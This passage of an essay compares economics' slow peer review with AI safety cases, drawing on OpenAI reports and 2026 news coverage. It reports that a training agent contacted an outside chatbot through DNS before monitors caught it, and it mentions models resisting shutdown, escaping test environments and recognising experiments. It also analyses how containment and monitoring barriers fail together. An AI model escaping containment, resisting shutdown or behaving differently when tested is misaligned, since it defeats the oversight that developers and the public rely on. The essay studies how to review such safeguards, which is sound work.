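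Researchers can still study smaller events, such as a model that resists shutdown in an experiment or breaks out of a test environment. Leamer's reply to Angrist and Pischke applies here. However good the experiment, researchers need an assumption to apply its result to a more capable model with more at stake, and that model may also be better at recognising experiments.

Review in economics is also slow. By about 2000, a paper in a leading economics journal typically took around two years to get from submission to acceptance. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that David Robinson wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches in his three and a half years at the company, or about one every three and a half months. By the time a journal accepted a paper on one model, the company would have launched about seven more. Robinson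 said when he resigned that the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use *safety cases*, which reviewers can assess without waiting for a journal. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes safety cases for training the company's most advanced models. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another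 before release. The reviewers assess the safeguards as well as the model, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The tests for formal arguments suit safety cases well because a safety case concerns one system and leads to one decision. For example, a developer might argue in a safety case that a model in training can't do serious harm because it has no route to the internet and monitors would catch it if it found one. The conclusion may follow from the premises, but a reviewer should ask what "no route" and "catch" mean, and what evidence supports each premise.

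An incident at OpenAI has already tested both. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the company stopped the job two and a half hours after that. So the agent had a route, and "catch" meant a slower process than most readers would assume. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

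A safety case depends heavily on whether its barriers are independent. If containment and monitoring each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 times. If half of those failures have a common cause, such as a bug in shared software, they fail together at least once in 200 times. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's objection to counting models that share assumptions applies equally to counting safeguards that share software.

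Safety cases can also become a formality. A British Nimrod aircraft had one when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the case full of errors and blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The people writing the case already knew what it was supposed to conclude, like a theorist who works backwards from a result to the assumptions.

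OpenAI's guidelines try to prevent this. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. If a new problem undermines the case, a plan to pause all affected training must take effect immediately. Economics has nothing like this last rule, since an article usually stays in print and in use after someone shows that one of its assumptions is false.

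The dissenter could run most of the economists' tests. They could recalculate the risk with several premises weakened together, report which conclusions still hold under the weakest assumptions, and name the premise whose failure would do the most damage. But a dissenter from the same company may share the authors' assumptions and their interest in a launch, so the guidelines also give auditors enough access to check the evidence. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, urges the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases. The letter gives only one side of a disputed dismissal, but the request is sound whichever side is right. People outside the company cannot judge a safety case from its conclusion alone, and much of the evidence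 for its premises is in training records that only the company holds.
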